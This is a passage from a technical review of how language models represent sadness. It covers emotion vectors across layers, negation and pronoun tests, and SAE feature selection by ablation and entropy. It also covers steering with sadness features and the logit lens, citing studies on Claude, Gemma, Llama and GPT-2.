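The way the sadness vector is built adds to the problem. Suppose the four positive emotions each have a valence of +1 and the four negative ones −1. The seven emotions other than sadness then average +1/7, and subtracting that from sadness gives a vector with a valence of −1 − 1/7, or about −1.14. The vectors for anger, fear and disgust have the same valence. Subtracting only the average of those three from the sadness average would cancel the valence and leave whatever distinguishes sadness from other unpleasant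 emotions. The same subtraction is possible with Anthropic's much longer list, and it would give a vector better suited to telling a grieving widow from an angry one.

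## How the signal changes from word to context across layers

Most of the emotion-vector results so far come from a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues also followed their vectors through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of the current word, regardless of context. Later layers combine that word with the rest of the text and reflect the emotion relevant to what the model writes next. Whether the same model seems to track words or situations can therefore depend on which layer is measured.

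### "Feeling" and "not feeling"

One comparison uses two versions of a user's message, one saying that they are feeling a certain emotion now and the other saying that they are not. In early layers, the vector for that emotion is about equally active at the emotion word in both versions. By the late layers, it is still strongly active in the first version but has dropped to near zero in the negated one.

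The layer at which the versions separate depends on the token. At "now", which ends the user's statement, they already differ in early layers. This may be because "now" has no emotional tone of its own, so anything the vector detects there comes from context. At "sad", the word's own contribution may hide a small early effect of "not". At the colon after "Assistant", the emotion and the difference between the versions appear only in later layers.

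The model has already processed "not" when it reaches "sad", so the delay comes from the computation, not missing information. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that information about "not" moves to the negated word in early layers and later layers play little role in negation. That is somewhat earlier than in Claude, where the change at the emotion word happens in the middle to late layers.

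*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar change in much smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers found a single direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. In phrases such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" are negative along this direction in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later. Between layers 1 and 10, sentiment flipped at the negated word in 78 to 100 percent of 27 negation examples, depending on which of five methods the researchers used to find the direction.

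In GPT-2, a negated word ends up with the opposite sentiment, while in Claude the emotion vector's activation only falls to about zero. Both results make sense, because "Don't doubt it" is encouraging, but someone who isn't sad may not be happy either. A sadness feature should therefore be inactive on "not sad".

Neuronpedia's feature 15771, for "Sad" and related words, comes from layer 1 of GPT-2, where negation has had little effect on sentiment. The feature would probably also be active on "She isn't sad", but that wouldn't show how GPT-2 represents sadness in later layers.

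### The same party after "hard" or "good"

A second comparison uses two messages that differ by one word. A user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. In both versions, the couple is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and the user asks what to do.

The activity of the "happy" vector differs between the "hard" and "good" versions of the message, and at that word the difference is largest in early layers. Over the shared words about the party, the early layers show almost no difference, but the late layers still do. The late difference peaks at "throwing" and continues at a low level through the rest of the message. At the colon before Claude's reply, "happy" is much more active in the "good" version. In the Tylenol messages, the dose likewise affects the "terrified" vector only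 in later layers.

The party sentence has the same words in both versions, so a feature that tracks only those words could not produce this difference. But the late layers might only be carrying forward the tone of "hard", without representing a troubled marriage. One test would be to keep "hard" but change its meaning, as in "we have been training really hard lately for a dance contest". If the "happy" vector dropped just as much over the party sentence, the late signal would still depend on the earlier word "hard".

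### Two people with different emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both. At each emotion word, the matching vector is active from the early layers onward. When the text refers to one of the people again, for example by calling a calm friend "her", the activation of the vector for that person's emotion is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while that of the vector for the other person's emotion stays low.

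This is stronger evidence than the party test. If the late layers carried only the general mood of the text, both vectors would rise at both references, so the model must have connected each emotion with the right person. But the scenarios name the emotions, so the model could be retrieving a word attached to a person without inferring how anyone feels.

### How attention brings sadness to a neutral word

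A late feature can respond at a word like "her" because attention copies information from earlier tokens. An attention head, one of several units that do this in each layer, gives every token up to the current one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving out normalization, the head changes the sadness reading at token *t* by

$$\Delta_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s$$

where $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the weight on token *s*, and $v_s$ is the change that token would cause if it had all the weight.

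The table gives invented readings along a sadness direction at three depths for the text "Ana is grieving, but Ben is cheerful. I phoned her." It omits tokens that stay at zero throughout, except for "Ana".

| Token | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| grieving | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| comma | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| cheerful | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| first period | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
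| her | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.55 |

In the early layers, only the emotion words have a reading. Between the early and middle layers, an attention head puts two-thirds of each punctuation mark's attention on the emotion word just before it, so the comma receives 4.0 and the period receives −2.0.

A later head then acts at "her". Suppose it puts a weight of 0.5 on the comma, 0.3 on "grieving", 0.05 each on "cheerful" and the period, and the rest on tokens whose reading is zero. If each $v_s$ equals its token's middle reading, the change is 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 6.0 − 0.05 × 3.0 − 0.05 × 2.0 = 3.55. If the text ended with "him" instead, the head would put its large weights on Ben's half of the sentence. With 0.5 on the period, 0.3 on "cheerful", and 0.05 each on "grieving" and the comma, the change would be −1.4, which an SAE feature's ReLU would turn into zero.

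The later head can find the right tokens only if earlier layers have linked "grieving" and the comma to Ana. The earlier layers can do this because "Ana" comes before both tokens. The sadness feature stays at zero on the token "Ana" at every layer because the model processes that token before "grieving". Someone who measured the feature only there would wrongly conclude that it doesn't respond to Ana's grief.

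Tigges and colleagues found much of this mechanism in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. In their texts, two people love or hate parties, both are invited to a gala, and the last words are, for example, "John feels very". The attention heads they identified attend mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's preference, and write to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads use the information at those positions to predict "excited" or "nervous".

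To see how much the commas matter, the researchers replaced the model's activity on one text with its activity on another in which the preferences were reversed. Replacing activity only at the commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37 percent, about the same as replacing it only at the words before them (38 percent). Replacing both reduced it by 75 percent. In another version, each preference ended with a period and irrelevant text could follow it. With no irrelevant text, the periods had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases, but with 22 irrelevant tokens they had 1.15 times the effect.

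The model also uses sentiment information stored at commas when it classifies ordinary movie reviews. On reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, and removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent. A sadness feature that peaks at a comma may therefore be responding to a summary of the preceding clause.

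### The search for a lasting record

In the invented example, the reading at "phoned" is zero, although Ana is still grieving. The model could instead represent her grief at every token. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a representation with the logistic regression probe mentioned earlier. They trained it on a character's lines in dialogues. Each dialogue opens with a short description of how the character feels, and the five kinds of dialogue differ in whether the feeling shows.

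| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

These scores are well above chance (6.7 percent), but a probe that detects what a character feels should do best on naturally expressed emotion. This probe did better in three of the four conditions where the emotion is supposed to be hidden.

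The probe's accuracy is by far the lowest on the neutral topics, and the way the researchers made the dialogues may explain this. In the other four conditions, a language model wrote the character's lines while knowing the character's real emotion, so traces of it could have ended up in the lines despite the instructions. For the neutral topics, the researchers attached new preambles to everyday conversations that had nothing to do with the emotion, which makes this the cleanest of the five tests. The probe's accuracy there, 38.6 percent, is still almost six times better than guessing, so some information from the preamble reaches the later lines. But the preamble names the emotion, and the probe may be detecting a trace of that word.

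Because the probe failed to pick out emotional passages in natural text, Sofroniew and colleagues don't regard it as a detector of lasting emotional states. They suggest that if the model keeps such a state, it is either nonlinear, which this kind of probe can't detect, or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens. A token's key determines which later tokens attend to it, and its value is what they copy. In the second case, information about Ana's grief would stay at "grieving" and the comma until the model uses it.

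The search did find another kind of vector, which the researchers call emotion deflection vectors. These represent emotions that a speaker has reason to feel but doesn't show. The anger deflection vector, for example, is active when someone says "I am not angry" in a situation where they might well be. These vectors overlap very little with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. If a widower says "I'm fine, really", the ordinary sadness vector may be inactive even though the model represents his hidden sadness with a different vector.

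### What it would mean to track a character's sadness

The emotion vectors are active where Ana's sadness matters for the current or upcoming words, and may be inactive in between. A feature that tracked her sadness in the strongest sense would instead be active at every token from the moment she became sad until she recovered.

Sofroniew and colleagues also used dialogues between a person and an AI to compute separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The two sets of vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each set is much the same whether the person or the AI is speaking, and the pattern also holds for characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors built from stories are closer to the current speaker's set.

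Suppose Ana is sad and Ben is cheerful. The usual sadness vector should be active during Ana's lines, but during Ben's lines the model would represent her sadness mostly in the other direction. If Ben then became sad, the usual vector would be active during his lines, because it follows the sadness of whoever is speaking. The other direction seems to include the current speaker's reaction as well as the other person's feelings. For example, the vector for the other speaker's anger is closest to the current speaker's vectors for "sorry" and "guilty".

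A more realistic claim is that a feature is active when the text refers to Ana while she is sad, and inactive when it refers to Ben. Four short texts could test this without emotion words:

| Opening | "I phoned her." | "I phoned him." |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana's brother was buried today, and Ben's was married." | active | inactive |
| "Ana's brother was married today, and Ben's was buried." | inactive | active |

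The researcher would measure the feature at "her" or "him". The openings contain the same words, so a feature that carried forward the tone of "buried" would be active in all four cells. If the word "her" were linked to sadness, activation would be higher throughout the first column, and if the more recent event had a stronger effect, it would be higher throughout the second row. Only a feature that depends on who is bereaved should show the diagonal pattern.

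The existing two-person results concern emotion vectors, and a single SAE feature may behave differently. An SAE for a late layer could have one feature that is active at "grieving" and another that is active at "her", when the model retrieves the earlier information about grief. Only the second would pass this test, though both might be labeled "sadness".

### The right layer depends on the model

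Researchers can't rely on a late layer in every model. In June 2026, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* compared Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B layer by layer. At each layer, it found the axis along which the 171 emotion vectors vary most and measured that axis's correlation with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant each emotion is. The table gives the results for the stories Gemma wrote.

| Layer | Apertus (32 layers) | Gemma (42 layers) |
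|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Valence dominates the later layers of Apertus, but in Gemma it drops sharply after layer 16. Following Anthropic and measuring two-thirds of the way through each model gives a correlation of 0.57 in Apertus (layer 21) and 0.10 in Gemma (layer 28).

Gemma hasn't necessarily lost the valence information, because the correlation uses only the axis with the most variation. Suppose valence accounts for 30 percent of the variation at one layer and something else for 29 percent. If these shares swap at the next layer, the correlation can drop to almost zero while the emotions stay arranged in nearly the same way. The study found that the overall arrangement in Gemma stays similar, scoring at least 0.73 out of 1 between any two layers, and concluded that valence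 information is preserved. Training a separate probe to predict valence at each layer would better test whether that information fades.

Probes for particular emotions also peak at different depths. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), accuracy was highest halfway through Llama 3.2-3B and three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B, and slightly lower at the final layer.

Even within a model family, emotion vectors can start promoting their own emotion words at different depths. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, built emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models and measured how strongly each vector promotes its own emotion word, ranked against all 256,000 possible tokens. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the median rank was in the top 10,000 from the first layer onward. In the two 27-billion-parameter models,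 it started near chance, was still about 26,000 at layer 21, and reached the top 10,000 only at layer 23, halfway through the model. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because Google trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch.

This measures when a vector points toward the emotion's word in the output vocabulary. The model can have information about the emotion much earlier. When Hollowell built the vectors from the input embeddings alone, their main axis already correlated with human valence ratings at about 0.5 in all six models, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 two-thirds of the way through the layers.

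Sadness may also emerge at a different depth from happiness. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found that negative valence depends causally on early layers, while positive valence peaks in middle to late layers. But in the Gemma models Hollowell studied, words for positive emotions entered the top 10,000 no later than words for negative ones. The studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they don't provide a shared rule for which layers to search for sadness.

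Early layers can also respond to more than emotion words. Keeman's probes, for example, detected emotional texts without such words at fairly early layers. An SAE covers only the layer it was trained on, so if its sadness feature fails the negation or pronoun test, the next step is to repeat the test with SAEs from other layers of the same model.

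## Sadness, loss and crying as separate things to detect

A feature that passes every test of wording may still track loss, crying or general unpleasantness rather than sadness, because texts about sad people often include these too.

### An event, a feeling, a behavior and a tone

Loss is an event, sadness is a feeling and crying is a behavior. Unpleasantness, or negative valence, can describe either the event or the feeling, as *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) points out.

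*Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a work on video game characters, defines sadness by loss and lists crying as a notable sign, but adds that a sad person might not do anything. Sad texts also vary in what they mention. *Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model* (Casel, Heindl and Klinger, 2021) labels which parts of an emotion appear in a text. Of 136 sad passages of fiction, 69 percent evaluated an event, 49 percent described an outward expression and 31 percent reported a feeling. For 373 sad tweets, the shares were 87, 14 and 38 percent. The labels cover anything in the passage, so the outward expression may not be the sad person's.

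*An Analysis of Emotion Communication Channels in Fan Fiction* (Kim and Klinger, 2019) links signs of emotion to particular characters. In 81 of 109 cases of sadness (74 percent), the text gave no facial, vocal or bodily sign of it, so a detector for crying would miss at least those cases. The share was similar across all eight emotions (67 percent) and higher for disgust (91 percent).

A loss doesn't always make someone sad. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (Klinger, 2023) gives the example "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer had felt proud. Anyone testing a sadness feature therefore has to decide whether the right answer is what the person in the text feels or what readers infer.

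### Texts that pull them apart

Five short texts show how features for the four properties should differ:

| Text | Loss | Sadness | Crying | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Beaming, Rosa wiped her eyes all through her best friend's wedding." | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| "The day after his wife's funeral, he made a pot of tea and read the paper." | active | unclear | inactive | active |
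| "She left her umbrella on the train and bought another at the station." | active if it covers objects | inactive | inactive | weakly active |
| "Nothing had happened, but all day he felt heavy and hollow." | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| "She tore up the parking ticket and swore at the warden." | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

The umbrella text tests whether a feature responds to any kind of loss or only to bereavement. Changing it to "She lost her umbrella" would also test whether the feature responds to the word "lost".

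The bereaved man making tea is the difficult case, because the text never says how he feels. A sadness feature that is inactive there hasn't clearly failed, and a narrower grief feature may be active instead. Readers could settle what to expect by rating each text separately for the four properties. They can agree fairly well on sadness. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) had five readers guess the emotion behind each of 143 written English descriptions of sad events in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*. All five chose sadness for 97 descriptions, and at least three did for 131.

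Anger needs a closer comparison than the parking ticket, because that text involves no loss. Psychologists distinguish emotions partly by who or what a person holds responsible for an event, so a test can change only that:

- "The storm had flattened the barn his father built."
- "The neighbor had flattened the barn his father built."

The barn is gone in both versions and both are unpleasant, but in the second the man has someone to be angry at. A feature for loss or unpleasantness should respond about equally to both. A sadness feature should probably respond more to the first, though the man may well be sad in both. The test needs many minimal pairs like this one.

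Keeman's grief vignettes can't separate loss from sadness, because each describes a loss. Ordinary texts are not much better. A researcher could have readers rate a large collection for all four properties and then use regression to find which ratings best predict a feature's activity. But with two ratings that correlate at *r*, the standard error of each one's estimated effect grows by a factor of

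$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

If loss and sadness correlate at 0.9 across the texts, the standard error of each one's estimated effect is 1/√0.19, or about 2.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The study then needs about five times as many texts for the same precision. Writing texts like those in the table avoids this problem.

### Selecting features by ablation and selectivity

No published study has tested sadness features on a set like this, but *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, first posted in April 2026, offers another kind of evidence. Shu, Singh and ElSherief used SAEs for every layer of seven Gemma and Llama models to search for features for six emotions. They used 9,870 texts labelled with the emotions the writers themselves reported. They put each text into a prompt that ends "the emotion implied is:" and read the features at the last token.

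They first selected features that were active on at least 1 percent of the texts and whose average activity on texts about an emotion was in the top 10 percent. This step doesn't compare emotions, so a feature strongly active on every text would qualify for all six.

The next step was ablation, which means removing a feature and seeing what changes. Setting feature *i* to zero takes its contribution out of the residual stream:

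$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The model then finishes processing the prompt, and the researchers compare its logit for each emotion with the original logit. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. Raising one logit by 1 makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

Some features affected all six emotions about equally, while others mainly affected one or a few. To separate them, Shu and colleagues used normalized entropy. Let $w_e$ be the feature's effect on the logit for emotion *e*. The share of the total effect that goes to this emotion, and the entropy of the six shares, are

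$$p_e=\frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'}|w_{e'}|},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_e p_e\ln p_e$$

*H* is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion and 1 if it affects all six equally. The effects in this table are invented:

| Feature for | Sadness | Joy | Fear, anger and disgust, each | Surprise | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Bereavement | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
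| Crying, including tears of joy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Unpleasantness | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

For the first row, the shares are 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for sadness and 0.04 for each of the other five emotions. The sum of −*p* ln *p* is 0.179 + 0.644 = 0.822, and dividing by ln 6 = 1.792 gives 0.46.

Entropy therefore helps rule out features that detect general unpleasantness, which should affect several emotions. But it can't separate sadness from bereavement, because a detector for either would push the model toward the answer "sadness". Whether a crying feature passes depends on the cutoff and on how much the feature contributes to other answers.

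Shu and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the features into low-entropy and high-entropy groups, and kept the low-entropy group. They then ranked these features by effect, removed up to 30 of them together, and kept the smallest set beyond which removing more features made little difference.

### Many weak features for sadness

The table gives the averages over eleven combinations of model and SAE:

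| Emotion | Selected features per model | Average effect per feature on the emotion's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.040 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.098 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.563 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.507 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.378 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.277 |

An effect of 0.378 changes the odds of "sadness" against another answer by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2.8 for the typical fear feature. Sadness had more but weaker features than fear in ten of the eleven combinations. The exception was one SAE setting for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B, where sadness had 98 features and fear had 103.

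When Shu and colleagues copied a layer's features for one emotion, as a group, from a text about that emotion into a text about another, the model's answer often changed to the first emotion. Fear features succeeded most often, followed by sadness features.

The individual effects may be weak because many of the features cover only one kind of sad text. A bereavement feature that adds 1.26 to the logit on 30 percent of sad texts, and nothing on the rest, would have an average effect of 0.378, the same as a general sadness feature that adds 0.378 on every sad text. Reporting each feature's effect separately for deaths, breakups, failures and sadness without a cause would distinguish the two.

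Shu and colleagues looked for such divisions by clustering patterns of feature activity. In some models, joy divided into shared experiences and achievements, and disgust into physical contamination and offensive behavior. Sadness divided less cleanly, with most of its clusters overlapping on a central theme of loss, including absence, separation, bereavement and disrupted attachment. The published example texts cover only joy and disgust, so readers can't check this description against the sad texts.

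The shared core could mean that the features detect loss, or that they detect sadness and most of the sad texts happen to be about losses. The four collections that supplied the texts make the second explanation plausible. In one of them, ISEAR, people described events that had caused a given emotion. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, found that the topic of death in ISEAR was associated with the label "sadness". They also trained emotion classifiers with one topic left out at a time. The one trained without the texts about death did much worse on every topic, and it labelled a description of a close friend's unexpected death as joy.

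A second source is crowd-enVENT, from which Keeman also took texts. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) report that when they asked for sad events, they received so many accounts of loss and illness that they began asking some later participants to avoid common topics. For sadness, the final list of topics to avoid was death, illness, losing a job, failing an exam and being cheated on. These participants' texts would be good for testing whether the selected features activate only when a text describes a loss, although some probably describe losses that aren't on the list.

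### Emotion words and the question in the prompt

Shu and colleagues don't report how many of their texts contain emotion words, and their sources treat such words differently. enISEAR, the English collection from the 2019 study, replaces them with dots, according to *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021). For crowd-enVENT, the researchers removed emotion names from the 1,200 texts they showed to readers, out of 6,600. EXPRESS, a collection of Reddit posts, masks the words writers use to name their own emotions. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), which introduced EXPRESS, notes that not every emotion word in a post describes the writer's own feelings, so some can remain. None of these procedures targets words such as "funeral" or "tears".

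A later test in the study came closest to excluding these cues. Shu and colleagues had learned a multiplier for each selected feature to help the models name emotions. To check whether the improvement depended on obvious cues, they removed every text containing a word or word pair strongly associated with one label and balanced the six emotions, which left 1,332 texts. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each emotion equally. On these texts, the multipliers raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.65, about the same improvement as on the unfiltered texts, where it rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

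The models can therefore name emotions without the most obvious cues, and adjusting the features still helps. But the researchers chose the features using texts with those cues, and they report only each model's overall score, not how active the sadness features were on the filtered texts. Some of those features could still respond to particular words rather than to sadness. If "died" was one of the cues, the filter would also have removed many texts about bereavement, making the remaining texts less useful for studying loss.

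The prompt is also a problem, as it was in Keeman's study, because at the last token the model is about to name an emotion, so an active feature may represent the answer and not the situation. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the earliest selected features changed fewer than 20 percent of the correct answers, while removing those in the final layers changed up to about 80 percent. This increase is consistent with late features helping to produce the answer, but also with the model gathering evidence about the emotion gradually. Reading only the last token also misses features that were active earlier but no longer are.

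Changing the question would help, for example by ending the same text with "the color mentioned is:" or "the number of people present is:". If a feature stays active on sad texts regardless of the question, it is more likely to represent the situation. Researchers could also ask whether anyone in the text has died and whether anyone is crying, and measure how removing the feature changes each answer. If removing it affects the answer about death as much as the answer about sadness, the feature probably tracks bereavement.

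### Valence and finer emotions

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (November 2026) grouped texts by the similarity of a model's internal activity and compared the groups with human emotion labels. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is an exact match. In Llama-3.2-1B, agreement with 28 labels was 0.106 when the model read only the text and 0.171 when the prompt asked for the emotion. Asking for the emotion therefore improved the match, at least in this one small model. They used the emotion prompt for all their main results.

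Those results concern seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 36,308 Reddit comments, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or as "neutral". Iyer and colleagues divided the comments into clusters with k-means, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 35. In every model, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters, which mostly followed valence. Treating one cluster as positive and the other as negative gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative comments) of 78 to 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

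More clusters did reveal finer differences. Iyer and colleagues counted how many clusters each set of labels needed to reach 95 percent of its best agreement:

| Labels | Clusters needed |
|---|---|
| Four kinds of sentiment | 2–4 |
| Six broad emotions and neutral | 3–6 |
| 27 emotions and neutral | 13–17 |

At best, agreement with the 28 labels was only 0.17 to 0.21. Two comments with the same label were in the same cluster 14 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 6 percent for comments with different labels within one broad emotion, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3 percent for comments with labels from different broad emotions.

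Grief and sadness ranked among the eleven most overlapping of the 378 possible pairs of labels in every model. Since most pairs of negative emotions ranked lower, shared unpleasantness alone is unlikely to explain the overlap. But the overlap doesn't show that the models treat grief as just another case of sadness, because many of the comments labelled "sadness" may also be about deaths. Only 39 comments had the label "grief", so the pair's exact rank is uncertain. The rankings also depended on the clustering method, and related emotions clustered together much less consistently with a different algorithm and distance measure.

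As in Keeman's study, the finer information can be present even when the clusters are weak. The average positions of the 28 labels varied along the equivalent of about 8 to 12 dimensions, far more than valence alone would need. Linear probes also recovered much of the detail, with macro-F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.40 for the 28 labels, 0.51 to 0.56 for the broad emotions and 0.62 to 0.65 for sentiment.

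For a sadness feature, these results make valence a serious alternative explanation, so angry and frightened texts are better controls than happy ones.

The probe scores don't show whether the models can distinguish grief from other sadness. Iyer and colleagues trained one probe on all 28 labels at once and kept 15 percent of the comments for the final test, and only about six of those were about grief. A probe trained only to separate grief from sadness would be more informative if it had several hundred examples of each and many of the sad texts involved no loss.

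## What sadness features make a model write, in English and other languages

Most of the tests so far measure which texts activate a feature. A feature also changes what the model writes next, and this effect doesn't have to match the texts that activate the feature, because an SAE learns its encoder weights and decoder directions separately.

The text a feature responds to can differ widely from the text it makes a model write. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) describes a Llama feature that picked out scenes about confused characters better than any other feature. But when the researchers added it to the model's activity, the model wrote about people lost in a city, and no text counted as confused at any of the four strengths they tried. The feature promotes the words "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Similarly, a feature that is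 active on scenes of grief could make a model write about churches.

### The logit lens

The quickest way to estimate what a feature makes a model write is the logit lens. To score a possible next token *v*, a model multiplies the final residual stream by a list of learned weights for that token, $\mathbf{u}_v$. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the same weights directly to the feature's decoder direction:

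$$\ell_i(v)=\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_v$$

Neuronpedia lists the tokens with the highest scores as promoted tokens. If a feature scores 0.3 for "tears" and has an activity of 4, it adds 1.2 to the logit of "tears", ignoring normalization. This multiplies the probability of "tears" by about 3.3 relative to that of a token whose logit stays the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to Claude's emotion vectors, which are averages over stories. The "sad" vector most strongly promotes "mour" (the start of "mourning"), "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying". It most strongly suppresses "excited", "excitement" and exclamation marks. The promoted tokens cover bereavement, crying and loneliness, so we can't tell from them which of these the vector represents. The suppressed tokens suggest that the vector makes the writing quieter as well as sadder.

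The words a feature promotes can differ from the words that activate it, so a list of sad words is compatible with a feature for the concept or a feature for a specific word. A feature that activates on a widower clearing out a wardrobe could promote "grief" because that word often comes next in such a story. A feature for the word "sad" is unlikely to promote "sad", since people rarely write the word twice in a row. GPT-2's feature for "Sad", for example, promotes "der", which completes "Sadder". But some word features do promote their own trigger, especially in early layers of models such as GPT-2, which use the same numbers to represent a token as input and to score it as output.

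The logit lens also misses whatever later layers do with the feature. Let $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ be the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and let $G(\mathbf{x})$ be everything the later layers add to a stream that starts as **x**. Again leaving out normalization, adding an amount α of the feature changes the logit of token *v* by

$$\Delta(v)=\alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_v+\big[G(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i)-G(\mathbf{x})\big]\cdot\mathbf{u}_v$$

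The logit lens covers only the first term. Steering, which adds the feature while the model writes, captures both.

### A three-stage search

Presa and de Oliveira used both methods to search for features that make a model write about a given emotion. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both trained to follow instructions, and with an SAE of 131,072 features about halfway through each model. The search has three stages:

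1. The logit lens scores every feature by how strongly it promotes a list of words for the emotion, and the top 15 go on.
2. A language model rates each candidate's 25 most promoted tokens from 1 to 10 for how well they fit the emotion.
3. The researchers steer with the best two candidates while the model writes short scenes. Five language models then each choose one of twelve emotions for every scene, and a scene counts as a hit if at least three choose the intended one.

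The researchers call the resulting features "naming-gates", because they are supposed to promote the name of an emotion.

The amount of steering, α, is between 8 and 14 for most features in Llama and between 200 and 1,200 in Gemma, probably because Gemma's residual stream contains much larger numbers. Presa and de Oliveira attribute the difference mainly to the lengths of the decoder directions, but their steering formula already divides by the length, and the lengths they report vary only from 0.87 to 2.14.

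### One sadness feature in each model

The published sadness feature for Llama is number 86564. All five scenes written with it counted as sad, but the researchers describe the tokens it promotes most as junk. It therefore doesn't fit their definition of a naming-gate, and the first stage of their search would have missed it. They carried it over from an earlier version of their list.

The sadness feature is more interesting for the question of concept or wording if it doesn't directly promote sad words, because later layers must then turn its contribution into sad writing. Presa and de Oliveira found the same pattern for awe, where the feature promotes "atmospheric" and "feeling" but all three scenes counted as awe. The horror feature promotes word endings such as "-lessly" and "-fulness", and it succeeded in all seven scenes.

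Tokens that match an emotion well can also be a poor guide to what a feature makes the model write. A feature that promotes "comedy" and "comedian" got the top rating of 10 for amusement, but two of the three scenes the model wrote with it counted as embarrassed. So promoting an emotion's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing the emotion.

Gemma's sadness feature, number 10429, succeeded in both scenes at each of four strengths from 200 to 1,200. No other feature in either model worked over such a wide range.

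These samples are small. If Llama's feature produced sad scenes only 55 percent of the time, it would still get five hits out of five in about 5 percent of such tests. The stated standard for confirming a feature is at least four hits in seven scenes, with fewer than two for any other emotion. Most Gemma features had only two scenes at their chosen strength, too few to apply that standard.

No human readers checked the judges, and agreement among the five varied between tasks, with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) ranging from 0.28 to 0.77. The labels also depend on which answers the judges could choose from. When one random feature made Llama write incoherent text, the judges labelled six of seven samples as "confusion". The description of the sadness option includes grief, so the judges would count a scene about a death as sad even if nobody in it seemed sad.

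Judges may also respond to single words. In other languages, the Gemma anger feature produced loops such as "and and and angry angry angry", which still counted as anger. A hit therefore doesn't show that the model described an emotional situation. The scenes need the same control as the test sentences in earlier sections. For example, someone could remove every emotion word and have judges label the scenes again.

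### Drift between sadness and boredom

Before settling on feature 10429, Presa and de Oliveira tried Gemma's feature 48527 for sadness. Its promoted tokens also got a rating of 10, but both scenes counted as bored at strengths of 400 and 800, and as sad only at 1,200. The researchers found the better feature by telling the rating model to penalize tokens that leaned toward boredom.

In Llama, an early candidate for a boredom feature instead promoted "tired", "defeat", "bleak" and "depressing", and five of the seven scenes written with it counted as sad. A later search found a feature that promotes "boring" and "bored", and all three scenes written with it counted as bored.

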